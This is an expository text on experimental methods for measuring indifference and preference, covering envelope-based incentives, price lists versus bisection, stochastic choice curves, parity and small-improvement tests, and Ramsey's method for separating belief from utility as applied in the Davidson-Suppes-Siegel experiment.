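Johnson and colleagues instead fix the paid choice before the experiment starts. Each subject picks a sealed envelope containing a complete choice, such as £72 today or £100 in a year, and keeps it until the end. The subject's answers during the experiment are instructions to the experimenter about what to do with the envelope. If our subject's answers put her indifference point between £65 and £68, the experimenter opens the envelope and gives her the £72. If the amount is £66 instead, her answers don't show which option she prefers, so she chooses on the spot. She can see that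 refusing good offers can't improve what is already in the envelope.

The same method works for matching. In one experiment, 30 students received a university mug that cost €5.95 in the shop. Each drew one of 50 envelopes containing offers between €0 and €10 for the mug, and wrote down the lowest price at which the experimenter should sell it. The experimenters told the students, "If you write what you want, then you get what you want!" The average price they wrote was €4.99.

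Subjects must believe that the envelope could match any question they are asked. If they know that no envelope contains more than £80, they have no reason to take care over an offer of £90. So in a longer experiment, where the sums could grow very large, Johnson and colleagues told subjects that at least one possible outcome was over €3,000.

### Comparing the procedures on time preferences

Hardisty and colleagues compared matching, a price list and bisection in two studies. In the second, 276 people compared $300 now with payments in six months, one year and ten years, and did the same for losses. Each person used one of the three procedures. The questions were hypothetical, so the study doesn't show how the procedures perform with real payments. The results for gains were:

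| | Matching | Price list | Bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time for the whole survey | 6.3 minutes | 7.8 minutes | 10.6 minutes |
| Dropped out | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Gave inconsistent answers at first | 0% | 2% | 13% |
| Median discount rate | 174% | 82% | 81% |
| Fit to the hyperbolic model (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Average correlation with behaviour | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The drop-outs and the inconsistent answers are related, because people who answered inconsistently had to start again, and nearly a quarter of them never finished.

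The behaviour in the last row included smoking, saving, exercise and paying off credit cards. The price list and bisection predicted it better than matching, but none of the procedures predicted it well. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the differences between people, and a correlation of 0.11 for about 1%. Subjects also chose once between a $100 gift certificate now and a $200 one in a year, with a chance of real payment. Matching predicted this choice about as well as the other procedures, though in the first study it had predicted a similar choice much worse than the price list had.

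In both studies, the hyperbolic model fitted the data from matching better than the data from the other procedures, perhaps partly because matching gives exact figures while the others give intervals. A good fit doesn't show that the discount rates are right, because people can be consistently wrong.

The discount rates depended heavily on the offers. In the first study, the list went up to $85,000, and the median rate for gains was 159% with the list and 75% with matching. In the second study, the list stopped at $10,000, and matching gave the higher median rate. An earlier study from the same laboratory used a list that stopped at $410 and found a median of 28%. Hardisty and colleagues suggest that people take the offers as a hint about which answers are reasonable. A short list also cuts off extreme answers. Someone who would need $1,000 next year to give up $250 now cannot say so if the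 list ends at $410.

The lists can't explain everything, because the median from matching also more than doubled between the two studies, which had different participants and different delays. The first study provides better evidence. Everyone in it did the matching task, some before a choice procedure and some after. Those who did it after gave significantly higher discount rates, so the offers they had just seen seem to have affected their answers.

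People also discounted losses significantly more when the list started with the largest amount. They discounted gains less in that order, but with only 38 people, that difference could have been chance.

### Hiding the search

A subject who can see that a series of questions is closing in on a number may stop treating them as ordinary choices. An experimenter can hide the pattern by alternating between several searches. The subject answers one question about the first pair of options, then one about the second, and so on. When the first pair returns, she may not notice that the new offer depends on her last answer about that pair.

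Pinto-Prades, Sánchez-Martínez and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing preference reversals*, tested this on 250 Spanish students, who imagined that they would die within days without treatment. One treatment offered a 95% chance of surviving with severe pain, and another offered a 30% chance of surviving in better health. The students chose between the treatments directly. They also valued each one separately, by finding the chance of a full recovery that would be just as good as the treatment. They then did the same for a second pair of treatments. A preference reversal occurred when a student chose one treatment but gave the other a higher value.

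The students valued the treatments using five procedures. Three made the search easy to see: ordinary bisection, a price list, and a "ping-pong" search, in which the offers jump between the two ends of the remaining interval. The other two hid the search, one by running four bisections at once and the other by asking every question for all four treatments in a mixed order.

Every student went through the experiment three times. By the third round, they had reversed their preferences in about 20% of the usable comparisons when they could see the search, and in about 11% when they could not. Careless mistakes should go both ways about equally often, but in 54 of the 55 reversals with a visible search, students favoured the treatment with the higher chance of survival when they valued it and the other treatment when they chose. With a hidden search, the split was 15 to 6, which could be chance.

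The effect depended on the treatments, however. When Pinto-Prades and colleagues combined each student's answers from all three rounds, 11 out of 100 students had reversed preferences for the first pair of treatments, whether the search was visible or hidden. For the second pair, 25 out of 100 did with a visible search and 12 out of 100 with a hidden one. These figures exclude the price list, which did worst. Practice also helped, as total reversals fell from 129 in the first round to 76 in the third.

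In the first round, 19 of the 50 students who were asked every question in a mixed-up order answered too inconsistently to produce an indifference interval. The four hidden bisections always produced one and needed fewer questions.

Hardisty and colleagues had also mixed several bisections together in their first study, and found no clear advantage over a price list. But every search compared a later payment with the same $300 now, so people may have noticed how the questions were being chosen. The researchers also measured how well the answers predicted behaviour, not whether people's valuations agreed with their choices.

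### Which procedure to use

Hardisty and colleagues recommend matching when time is short, when the experimenter needs an exact figure, or when nobody knows what range of offers would be sensible. They recommend choices for predicting what people will do outside the laboratory, and prefer a plain price list to bisection for this because it is simpler to run and predicts about as well. The experimenter should try out the range of offers on a few people first, and show different subjects the rows in different orders.

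Bisection makes more sense when the valuations need to agree with the subject's own choices, or when a list would be too long. The experimenter should hide the search among several others, repeat the first question at the end, and fix the paid choice in advance. Curve drawing is worth the training when the experiment needs many equated pairs from each person, as Slovic's did.

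## Deciding whether the subject is really indifferent

Every search ends with a number, but the subject may not be indifferent there. The simplest check is to ask again. Suppose a search puts a subject's indifference point at £66 today against £100 in a year. Offered that choice, she turns down the £66, then takes it when asked again ten minutes later. She may find the two options equally good, but she may also have misread one of the questions, slightly prefer one option without choosing it every time, or have no settled view about how they compare. The experimenter needs to know which before writing an equation that gives the two options equal value.

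### Choosing each option half the time

Theories such as expected utility assume that a person's preference between two options stays fixed, so they don't allow for decision noise. Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, list five ways to handle inconsistent answers. An experimenter can treat the deviant ones as mistakes. She can argue that the two questions were really different, since a dollar now is not quite the same as a dollar in ten minutes. She can take every inconsistency as a sign of indifference. She can define indifference by how often the subject chooses each option, as a rule for reading the data. Or, more ambitiously, she can make that definition part of the theory.

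Counting every inconsistency as indifference can lead to contradictions. Suppose a subject owns a lottery ticket, and she occasionally sells it for £6 and occasionally refuses £14. The experimenter would have to call her indifferent between the ticket and £6, and also between the ticket and £14, although she would rather have £14 than £6.

Most experimenters therefore use frequencies, and look for the level where the subject chooses each option half the time, as in the milkshake experiment. The idea comes from the psychology of perception. Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that Thurstone proposed in 1927 having a subject compare the same two lights many times. The light she picked more than half the time was the brighter one, and two lights she picked equally often were equally bright to her. Royden, Suppes and Walsh, in *A Model for the Experimental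 Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, instead varied a sure sum until the subject began to switch back and forth between it and a throw of a die. This takes fewer questions, but a subject whose choices are noisy may start switching well before the two options are balanced.

### Mosteller and Nogee's dice game

In *An Experimental Measurement of Utility*, Mosteller and Nogee (1951) applied the fifty-fifty definition to gambles with real money. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen took part, and fourteen finished the sessions, which ran for about four months in 1949.

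Each subject received a dollar at the start of an hour's play. The experimenters showed a card with a hand of poker dice, such as 66431, and a prize. A subject could refuse the bet or accept it and roll five dice. If the roll beat the hand, he won the prize. Otherwise he lost 5 cents. The prizes ran from 2.5 cents to $5.07. The subjects also had a card showing whether each offer was better or worse than a fair bet, and The Harvard Crimson reported that half of the offers were worse.

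For each hand, Mosteller and Nogee kept the odds fixed and varied the prize, because they thought people understood money better than probabilities. They then looked for the prize at which a subject accepted half the time. They gave a utility of 0 to no change and −1 to losing 5 cents, so at the indifference point

0 = *p* × *u*(prize) − (1 − *p*)

where *p* is the chance of winning. The utility of the prize is therefore (1 − *p*)/*p*. At a one-in-three chance this equals 2. If a subject accepts a prize of 10.5 cents half the time at those odds, then winning 10.5 cents has a utility of 2. Were utility proportional to money, the figure would be 2.1, so this subject gets slightly less from the gain than its size suggests. Seven hands, with chances of winning from about 67% down to 1%, gave seven points on each subject's utility curve.

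*Risk Aversion as a Perceptual Bias* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2017) reprints one subject's answers to one of Mosteller and Nogee's hands. His acceptance rate rose gradually with the prize instead of jumping from never to always, and it passed one half slightly above the 10 cents that would have made the bet fair. The students generally wanted better than fair odds, while the guardsmen would accept worse. Mosteller and Nogee used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets, and judged the predictions "not so good as might be hoped, but their general direction is correct".

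Some indifference points were hard to find. One subject in the pilot study behaved so erratically that he had no usable curve. Two students wanted such large prizes for the least likely wins that the experimenters could not afford to offer them. Another subject almost always refused to play against one hand, though he accepted the same or smaller prizes against hands that were harder to beat. He later said the hand felt unlucky. His answers about it were very consistent, but they didn't show what the money was worth to him.

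Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, raised a related objection to the whole design. Nearly every question asked whether the subject would play a gamble, so a subject who enjoyed gambling would accept more often. The point where he accepted half the time would then reflect his enjoyment of gambling as well as the value he put on the prize. They preferred to ask subjects to choose between two gambles, because the enjoyment of playing then mostly cancels out.

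### Fitting a curve to the answers

Suppose the experimenter offers the owner of the lottery ticket five different sums for it, each 20 times, mixed in with other questions.

| Offer | £6 | £8 | £10 | £12 | £14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times accepted, out of 20 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 19 |

She accepts £10 on 45% of occasions and £12 on 75%, so the fifty-fifty point lies between them. If acceptance rises in a straight line between the two, it reaches 50% a sixth of the way along, at £10.33.

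This calculation uses only two of the five offers. An experimenter can use all of them by fitting an S-shaped curve, usually the logistic curve

chance of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(offer − *m*)))

where *m* is the fifty-fifty point and *b* controls how steep the curve is. The best fit to these answers puts *m* at about £10.11 and *b* at about 0.65. The 22p between the two estimates is small compared with the uncertainty in either. With 100 answers this noisy, the experimenter can place the point only to within about 80p on either side.

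The steepness of the curve shows how reliably the subject tells better offers from worse ones. Near the crossing, each extra pound raises her chance of accepting by about 16 percentage points, and she reaches 75% about £1.70 above it. Psychologists who study perception use the same 75% mark as a threshold for telling two stimuli apart. Another subject might accept 7, 9, 10, 11 and 13 times out of 20. His fifty-fifty point is £10, almost the same as hers, but his curve is much flatter, and he would not reach 75% until nearly £18. Reporting only the two crossing points would make these subjects look alike, even though at £14 her choices are almost certain and his are not far from fifty-fifty.

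A flat curve doesn't show where the noise comes from. The subject may be bored, may not care much about money in these amounts, or may change his mind about the ticket from one day to the next. Noise from any source can make his choices disagree with his valuations or appear to violate expected utility, so it is worth measuring the noise before drawing either conclusion.

The noise may also move the crossing point. Khaw and colleagues propose that people perceive sums of money imprecisely, as they do the brightness of a light, and that it is sensible to adjust these unreliable impressions towards the sums one usually meets. In their model this makes large prizes seem smaller, so a person who only wants to maximise her winnings would still refuse a fair bet more than half the time. *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2021) develops the idea further. If Khaw and colleagues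 are right, a fifty-fifty point above the fair price doesn't establish that a subject values each extra cent less than the last. On its own, though, the model doesn't explain why the guardsmen accepted bets at less than fair odds.

A subject may also remember accepting £10 and accept it again to be consistent, which makes her seem more decided than she is. This is easier to avoid with language models, because an experimenter can ask the same question in a fresh conversation each time. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, asked six models, now well out of date, whether a user should accept money for waiting an hour. They made each offer five times and fitted a logistic curve to the answers. The price at which a model was equally likely to say yes or no ranged from €0.20 to €11.09, and rewriting the question in the first person cut one model's price from €5.32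 to €2.49. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested twelve models on choices between investments. Changing an option's position in the list, or adding a third option worse than both, could change how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. The models' ranking of the options was mostly stable, so the effect was visible in their choices only near indifference.

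### Four states that can look like indifference

A fifty-fifty split may mean that the subject is truly indifferent, so that any improvement to either option would decide her choice, or that she has a slight preference hidden by noise. Someone who would choose the ticket 60% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of choosing it 10 times or fewer in 20 repeats. Telling 60% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes roughly 200 repeats. In practice, mistaking a slight preference for indifference often matters little. On the first subject's curve, a 60% preference means that the offer is about 62p from the fifty-fifty point, and an experimenter who only needs the ticket's value to the nearest pound can ignore that difference.

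Another subject might value the ticket only within an imprecise range. He says that less than £9 is too little, that more than £12 is plenty, and that he has no view about the sums in between. If he picks at random inside the range, his acceptance rate will stay near one half from £9 to £12 instead of climbing. With 20 answers at each offer, this flat stretch is hard to tell from a gentle slope, so the experimenter needs more repeats at closely spaced offers.

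He may also always keep the ticket when he isn't sure. He will then refuse everything up to £12 and accept everything above it. His curve will be a sharp step, so £12 will look like a very precise indifference point when it is only the top of the range where he is unsure. An experimenter can detect this by asking separately for the largest sum he would definitely refuse and the smallest he would definitely accept. Another test is to give him the £12 first and offer him the ticket in exchange. If he now keeps the £12 whenever he is unsure, the step will move down to about £9. Loss aversion could produce a similar gap, so the separate questions are better evidence.

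Finally, the subject may be unable to compare the options at all. Andersson and Hsieh (2021), in *Incommensurable Values*, call options incomparable when neither seems to be at least as good as the other, and give the example of studying to become a lawyer or a philosopher. If an experimenter forces a student to choose between them and she does so on a whim, she may pick each career half the time.

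### The small-improvement test

Philosophers use small improvements to distinguish exact equality from the other states. *The possibility of parity* (Chang, 2002) discusses someone who thinks neither a career in accounting nor one in skydiving is better. A £500 raise would make the accounting career slightly better. If the two careers were exactly equal before the raise, accounting would now have to be better than skydiving too, because anything better than one of two equal things is better than the other. But many people would still not say that it is. If a slightly improved A is still not preferred to B, then A and B were not exactly equal in value.

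If the subject says that Flat 2 at £1,000 is as good as Flat 1, the experimenter can test this by taking £5 off Flat 2's rent and asking again. If she was exactly indifferent, she should now prefer Flat 2. If she still has no preference, £1,000 was one of several rents that seemed about right to her, and the £6.67 a minute that the experimenter calculated from it is only one value in a range.

Philosophers disagree about how the two careers relate if they are not equally good. Chang thinks they are "on a par", a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. She uses the chaining argument to show that things on a par are still comparable. She starts with a skydiving career so miserable that accounting is plainly better, then improves it a little at a time until it becomes the real one. The miserable career is comparable with accounting, and it seems that no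 single small improvement could make two comparable things incomparable, so the real career must be comparable with accounting too. The assumption about small steps is the weak point, since the drinker with 1,000 cups of coffee cannot taste any single step but can taste the difference they add up to.

In *The small improvement argument* (2008), the philosopher Nicolas Espinoza replies that the test can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness. Words like "tall" have borderline cases, and an extra millimetre doesn't make a borderline tall man definitely tall. "Better than" may work the same way. It might be neither clearly true nor clearly false that accounting is better than skydiving, and an extra £500 would leave it unclear. This changes little for an experimenter, because in both cases the subject has no exact indifference point to report.

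It matters more whether the subject simply doesn't know her own preference. She might value one career more without having worked it out, and then her shrug at the £500 would show only that she hadn't noticed. Chang, in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that in the hard cases the person isn't merely ignorant of whether one career is better than, worse than or equal to the other. That may hold for someone who has thought about the careers for years. But a laboratory subject has often thought about a lottery ticket for ten seconds, so ignorance is a much more likely explanation, and the experimenter should give her more time and information before running the test.

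Decision noise weakens the test further. If the ticket owner with the fitted curve is offered 50p more than her fifty-fifty point, her chance of accepting rises only to 58%. She would therefore fail a single small-improvement question 42% of the time, even if the fifty-fifty point were exactly what the ticket was worth to her.

It is also unclear what passing would look like when choices are noisy. One natural requirement is what Davidson and Marschak call strong stochastic transitivity. If a subject chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Let A be £10.50, B be £10 and C be the ticket, and suppose she sells the ticket for £10 exactly half the time. She would surely choose £10.50 over £10 nearly every time, say on 99 occasions out of 100. She should then sell the ticket for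 £10.50 on at least 99 occasions out of 100, but her curve implies that she would do so on only 58.

So an ordinary noisy subject breaks the requirement, most likely because weighing a sum of money against a ticket adds noise that comparing two sums doesn't. She does meet the weaker condition of selling for £10.50 at least half the time. An experimenter therefore can't expect a small improvement to show at once whether a subject is indifferent, and should look at how the acceptance rate changes as the improvement grows. For this subject, adding £2 should raise the rate to 79%, an increase that about 20 repeats can usually detect. If the rate stays at one half, an imprecise range or incomparability becomes the better explanation.

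### Letting subjects take both

All these tests force the subject to choose. Rosenberger, Peterson and Loomis (2002), in *Applying a Method of Paired Comparisons to Measure Economic Values*, argue that a forced choice reveals as many differences as possible, and that indifference will still show up as an equal number of choices for each option, over repeats by one person or across many people. An even split over one person's repeats does suggest indifference, but an even split across many people doesn't, because half of them may strongly prefer one option and half the other. When Rosenberger and colleagues repeated some questions, they replaced the old answers with the new ones, which treats a change of mind as the correction of a mistake.

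The alternative is to let subjects choose more than one option. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, did this with 138 people at the University of St Andrews. There were six possible rewards, each a pair of £10 gift cards for places like supermarkets, coffee shops and a bookshop. The subjects saw 50 menus of two, three or four rewards and could tick as many as they liked on each. At the end, the computer picked one menu at random. Subjects who had ticked everything on it received one of its rewards at random and kept all of their cash payment. The others made a final choice from it, and lost some of the cash if they chose a reward they hadn't ticked.

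Ticking everything is therefore risky for someone with a preference, because the draw might give her the worse reward, but harmless for someone who is indifferent. The subjects ticked everything on 16% of the two-item menus, 6.5% of the three-item menus and 3% of the four-item menus, and 71% of them did so at least once.

Gerasimou then asked how many of a subject's 50 answers he would have to discard before the rest fitted a single ranking of the rewards, with ties allowed. For 100 of the 138 subjects the number was 15 or fewer, which he counted as a good approximation. Among those 100, 83% had at least one tie in the ranking that fitted them best, and the average number of ties was more than three. Simulated random choosers never needed fewer than 25 discards. A ranking that leaves out up to 30% of someone's answers describes her only roughly, so the number of ties is less certain than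 their existence.

The 16% could be too low, because an indifferent subject loses nothing by ticking just one reward and so has no incentive to report the tie. It could also be too high, because someone who can't compare two rewards, or doesn't want to make the effort, may tick both and leave the choice to the draw. Subjects took longer when they ticked both (7.6 seconds, against 5.8 for one), perhaps because these decisions were harder. But Gerasimou points out that ticking a second box also takes time.

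According to Gerasimou, an earlier experiment by Bouacida used a stronger incentive. Subjects chose among tasks, earned a small bonus for each extra task they ticked, and then received one of the ticked tasks at random. The bonus gives an indifferent subject a reason to tick everything, but it can also lead people with slight preferences to do so. If the bonus is 10p and a subject values one option 15p more than the other, ticking both costs her 7.5p on average and earns her 10p. When she ticks both, the experimenter therefore learns that she values them within 20p of each other, which may be close enough for many purposes.

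Letting the subject postpone the choice could help to identify the other states. Someone who is exactly indifferent gains nothing by waiting, so she should not pay even a penny to delay. A subject who hasn't worked out her preference, or who finds the options hard to compare, might pay for time to think, though a tired subject might postpone just to finish sooner. A small improvement works here too. If a subject ticks both of two gift cards, the experimenter can add £1 to one and offer the pair again. If she still ticks both, and £1 matters to her, she did not value the original cards exactly equally.

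## Using one indifference to separate belief from value

When a subject finds two flats equally good, the experimenter learns how she trades time against money. Bets are harder to interpret, because their value to her depends on both how much she wants the prize and how likely she thinks she is to win it. Suppose she finds £65 for certain as good as a bet that pays £100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it doesn't. This gives the experimenter one equation with two unknowns: how likely she thinks rain is, and how much she values £65 relative to £100. If every pound matters equally to her, she must think rain is 65% likely. If the value of money to her grows with its square root, £65 is worth 81% as much to her as £100, so she must think rain is 81% likely. If it grows with the square, she must think rain is 42% likely.

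Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, compared separating belief from value to "separating two different co-operating forces". He wanted to measure how strongly people believe things, and he didn't think they could do this by examining their feelings, because the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. He looked instead at how far a person would act on a belief, and he thought offering bets was basically the right way to find out. But money bets have several faults. An extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change what a person thinks. Small stakes reduce the first problem, but people may not bother to think about them.

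His solution was to find one indifference that reveals a belief regardless of how much the person values the prizes. The experimenter can then use that belief to measure how much the person values other things, and use those values to measure every other belief.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey assumed that people choose roughly as expected utility theory describes, so that a bet is worth the average of its prizes' utilities, each weighted by how likely the person thinks that prize is. He knew this wasn't exactly true, and compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although physicists know it to be false.

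The experimenter first needs a proposition whose truth or falsity doesn't matter in itself to the subject. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral, using "ethically" to refer to what a person wants rather than to morality. For most people, "the die will land on an odd number" is probably neutral, but "my team will win the match" is not.

Next, take two prizes, *a* and *b*, and suppose the subject prefers *a*. Offer her a choice between "*a* if *p*, *b* if not" and "*b* if *p*, *a* if not", where *p* is a neutral proposition. If she thinks *p* more likely than not, she should choose the first bet, and if she thinks it less likely, the second. Suppose she is indifferent. Writing *p* for the strength of her belief as well, and *u* for utility, this means that

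*p* × *u*(*a*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*b*) = *p* × *u*(*b*) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*a*)

which rearranges to

(2*p* − 1) × (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*)) = 0

She prefers *a* to *b*, so the second bracket is not zero. The first must therefore be zero, which means her probability for *p* is one half. This holds however much she prefers *a* to *b*, and the experimenter doesn't need to know how often *p* really happens.

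With an even bet available, the experimenter can compare steps in value. Suppose the subject is indifferent between "*a* if *p*, *d* if not" and "*b* if *p*, *c* if not". Both halves of each bet now have the same weight, so the weights cancel and *u*(*a*) + *u*(*d*) = *u*(*b*) + *u*(*c*). Therefore

*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*) = *u*(*c*) − *u*(*d*)

and the step from *b* to *a* is as big as the step from *d* to *c*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* work through the same algebra and show where neutrality comes in. Without it, the experimenter would have to write the utility of "*a* and *p*" on one side and "*a* and not *p*" on the other, and could not treat them as the same number.

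*Ramsey's Representation Theorem* (Bradley, 2004) describes how to build a full utility scale by finding midpoints. Suppose £0 has a utility of 0 and £100 has a utility of 1. If the subject finds £40 as good as an even bet between them, £40 has a utility of 0.5. If she finds £65 as good as an even bet between £40 and £100, £65 has a utility of 0.75. The experimenter can make the steps as fine as she likes, and can extend the scale upwards by finding a sum such that the subject finds £100 as good as an even bet between £0 and that sum.

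The experimenter can now go back to the bet on rain. For a bet on any proposition that pays *a* if it is true and *b* if not, Ramsey defined the strength of belief as

(*u*(sure prize) − *u*(*b*)) / (*u*(*a*) − *u*(*b*))

where the sure prize is the one the subject finds as good as the bet. She accepted £65 in place of the bet on rain, so her belief is 0.75, and the three guesses of 65%, 81% and 42% were all wrong. Rain doesn't have to be neutral at this stage, but the prizes must then include the weather. If she hates getting wet, the experimenter has to measure the value of "£100 and a wet day", not of £100 alone.

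Ramsey also measured conditional beliefs, using bets that the experimenter calls off if some condition fails. From these definitions and his assumptions about preference, he proved that a person's beliefs follow the ordinary laws of probability, for example that belief in *p* and belief in not-*p* add up to one. This proof isn't an independent argument that people ought to follow those laws, because the method takes expected utility for granted. Bradley thinks the method works much better as a theory of measurement. If someone's preferences satisfy Ramsey's axioms, there are numbers that represent their beliefs and values.

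### What goes wrong without a neutral event

Suppose an experimenter skips the first step and uses a football match. The event is that the subject's team wins its semi-final, the better prize is a ticket to the final, and the other prize is a restaurant voucher. The ticket is worth 90 to her if her team gets through and 30 if it doesn't, while the voucher is worth 20 either way. If she is indifferent between "ticket if they win, voucher if they lose" and "voucher if they win, ticket if they lose", then

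90*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20*p* + 30(1 − *p*)

and *p* is one in eight. The experimenter, who doesn't know that a win makes the ticket more valuable, would record her belief as one half.

This mistake would distort every later measurement. Suppose the subject values each pound equally, whoever wins the match. She finds £10 as good as a bet that pays £80 if her team wins, because she thinks the team has only a one in eight chance. The experimenter takes her team's chance to be even, so he concludes that £10 is worth half as much to her as £80. If he keeps finding midpoints in the same way, he will conclude that £40 is worth about 97% as much as £80. Suppose she then finds £40 as good as a bet that pays £80 if it rains. She thinks rain is as likely as not, but the experimenter will report that she is about 97% sure of it.

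Testing a second pair of prizes would reveal the error. Ramsey assumed that a subject who is indifferent to swapping one pair of prizes is indifferent to swapping any pair. But with prizes of £80 and nothing, this subject would much rather bet on her team losing.

An event can matter to the subject without spoiling the test. If a win pleased her by the same amount whichever prize she held, that pleasure would appear on both sides of the equation and cancel. The event spoils the test only if it changes how much more she values one prize than the other.

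### Offering whole worlds

Ramsey's prizes were entire possible courses of the world, rather than tickets or sums of money. He imagined an experimenter who had convinced the subject that he had "the power of the Almighty" and could bring any of them about. Bradley discusses the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's objection that, to believe someone can make tomorrow sunny if a coin lands heads, a person would have to change many of her other beliefs. The method would therefore disturb what it is supposed to measure. Ramsey had made the same complaint about ordinary bets.

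Bradley replies that the experimenter can ask the subject which possibility she would prefer to be true, without pretending to control the weather. This relies on her judgement of her own preferences, which Ramsey's talk of choices might seem to rule out. But it doesn't require her to put a number on the strength of a belief, which was the kind of introspection he distrusted. The problem is also much smaller in a laboratory with small money prizes, because the experimenter can pay them.

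### The Stanford experiment

In their dice game, Mosteller and Nogee calculated the utility of a prize from the real odds of winning it. According to Moscati, the psychologist Ward Edwards pointed out in 1953 that this was a serious weakness, because bettors' own probabilities often differ from the real ones. For example, when the real chance of winning was one in three, Mosteller and Nogee's formula gave the prize a utility of 2. If that chance felt to the subject like one in four, the formula would give 3.

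Two philosophers at Stanford, Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, tried to avoid this by using Ramsey's method. Neither had run an experiment before, so they brought in the psychologist Sidney Siegel. They tested 19 male students in spring 1954, reported the results in 1955 and published them as a book, *Decision Making*, in 1957.

Davidson and colleagues recruited students who had signed up for dull work, such as stapling, at a dollar an hour. When a student arrived, the experimenters told him that a subject had cancelled and that he could gamble with his two hours' wages instead of working. If he lost all the money, he would have to do the stapling for nothing. Only one person declined. The experimenters had promised the employment service, without telling the students, that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

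The hardest part was finding an event that people considered as likely to happen as not. In pilot studies, most subjects preferred one side of a coin to the other, or odd numbers on a die to even ones or the reverse, and matching two coins failed as well. The experimenters then had a die made with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, because people associate these syllables with almost nothing. Two similar dice had other syllables, and the experimenters switched between the dice so that a run of luck with one syllable wouldn't affect the next choice.

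They then tested Ramsey's swap to the nearest cent. For example, a subject could bet on ZOJ to win 5 cents or on ZEJ to win 6 cents, and would lose 5 cents if he was wrong. If he thought the syllables equally likely, he should take the extra cent, whichever syllable it was on. All 19 subjects passed this test with several pairs of prizes.

To measure utility, the experimenters gave losing 4 cents a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents a utility of 1. They then looked for the loss *c* that made an even bet between winning 6 cents and losing *c* as good as losing 4 cents for certain. At that point 1 + *u*(*c*) = −2, so *u*(*c*) is −3. Using *c*, they found the win with a utility of 3, and then the amounts with utilities of −5 and 5.

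The subjects always had to choose one bet, and nearly always made the same choice when they saw the same pair again. The experimenters therefore worked with the two neighbouring amounts between which the choice changed. In one of their illustrations, a subject compares winning 12 cents or losing *x* with winning 6 cents or losing 11. He takes the first bet when *x* is 16 or 17 cents and the second when it is 18 or 20, so the point of indifference lies between 17 and 18. Each new amount depends on the limits of the earlier ones, so the ranges tend to widen further from the starting amounts. The results for two of the subjects, in cents, were:

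| Utility | −5 | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If every cent mattered equally | −24 | −14 | −4 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| One subject | −18 to −15 | −11 to −10 | −4 | 6 | 11 to 12 | 14 to 18 |
| Another subject | −35 to −29 | −12 to −11 | −4 | 6 | 16 to 18 | 43 to 50 |

These numbers would mean little if they didn't also predict choices that weren't used to calculate them. If the six amounts are equally spaced in value, a subject should be indifferent between other pairs of bets too. For example, a bet that either wins 6 cents or takes the biggest loss should be as good as one that loses either 4 cents or *c*, because 1 − 5 equals −1 − 3. The experimenters ran four checks of this kind, and 15 of the 19 subjects passed them all. Of the other four, two hadn't really wanted to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed aware that their choices were erratic.

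The first of these checks is weaker evidence than the others, since some subjects passed it partly because the experimenters had adjusted the scale to fit. The search for *c* compares a gamble with a certain loss, so a subject who enjoys gambling will give a distorted answer. If the first check failed, the experimenters moved *c* by a cent, recalculated the later amounts and tried again. They did this for about a third of the subjects, and twice for one of them.

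Of the 15 subjects who passed, 12 did not value money in proportion to its amount. For example, the first subject in the table chose between a bet that would either lose 4 cents or win *x* cents and a bet that would win either 6 or 11 cents. Someone who wanted the highest average winnings would switch to the first bet when *x* passed 21. This subject switched when *x* was between 14 and 18, as his utilities implied. No subject was consistently cautious or consistently reckless across the whole range.

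The experimenters measured eight subjects again, a few days to several weeks later. In 42 of 48 comparisons the new range overlapped the old one, and three subjects reproduced their earlier results exactly. Four of the six failures came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

They then used the utilities to measure a belief, as Ramsey had proposed. They made a die that could land on only four sides and had subjects bet on one of them. A subject who believed that the chance was one in four should find these two bets equally good:

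- a win with utility 3 if the side comes up, and a loss with utility −1 if it doesn't
- a loss with utility −3 if the side comes up, and a win with utility 1 if it doesn't

The experimenters varied the −1 until the subject changed his choice. If he was indifferent at −0.6, then 3*p* − 0.6(1 − *p*) = −3*p* + (1 − *p*), so *p* is about 0.21.

They repeated this with two other sets of prizes, because a belief shouldn't depend on what the subject stands to win. For five of the seven subjects, the three measurements were compatible. Four of these five put the chance of the side coming up below 0.25, and the average was about 0.21. Seven subjects are too few to show that people generally underrate such chances, but the result shows that an experimenter can get a consistent figure for belief without assuming the real odds.

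Davidson and colleagues acknowledged that the method works only when the experimenter can adjust a prize in small steps, and that the subject may notice that his answers affect later offers. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, tried to extend the approach to prizes other than money. Moscati describes their 1955 experiment in which seven music students chose between gambles on classical records. Many of the choices were intransitive, probably because the records seemed too similar, and this made it hard even to rank the records. The method also requires the experimenter to find an even event, a step the later tradeoff method avoids.

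### Objections to ethical neutrality

Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, noted that Ramsey never gave a sustained argument that neutral propositions exist, but made their existence his first axiom. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, argues that this axiom is a poor foundation for a definition of belief. It's unclear how the definition would apply to someone for whom no proposition is neutral, though she would presumably still have beliefs.

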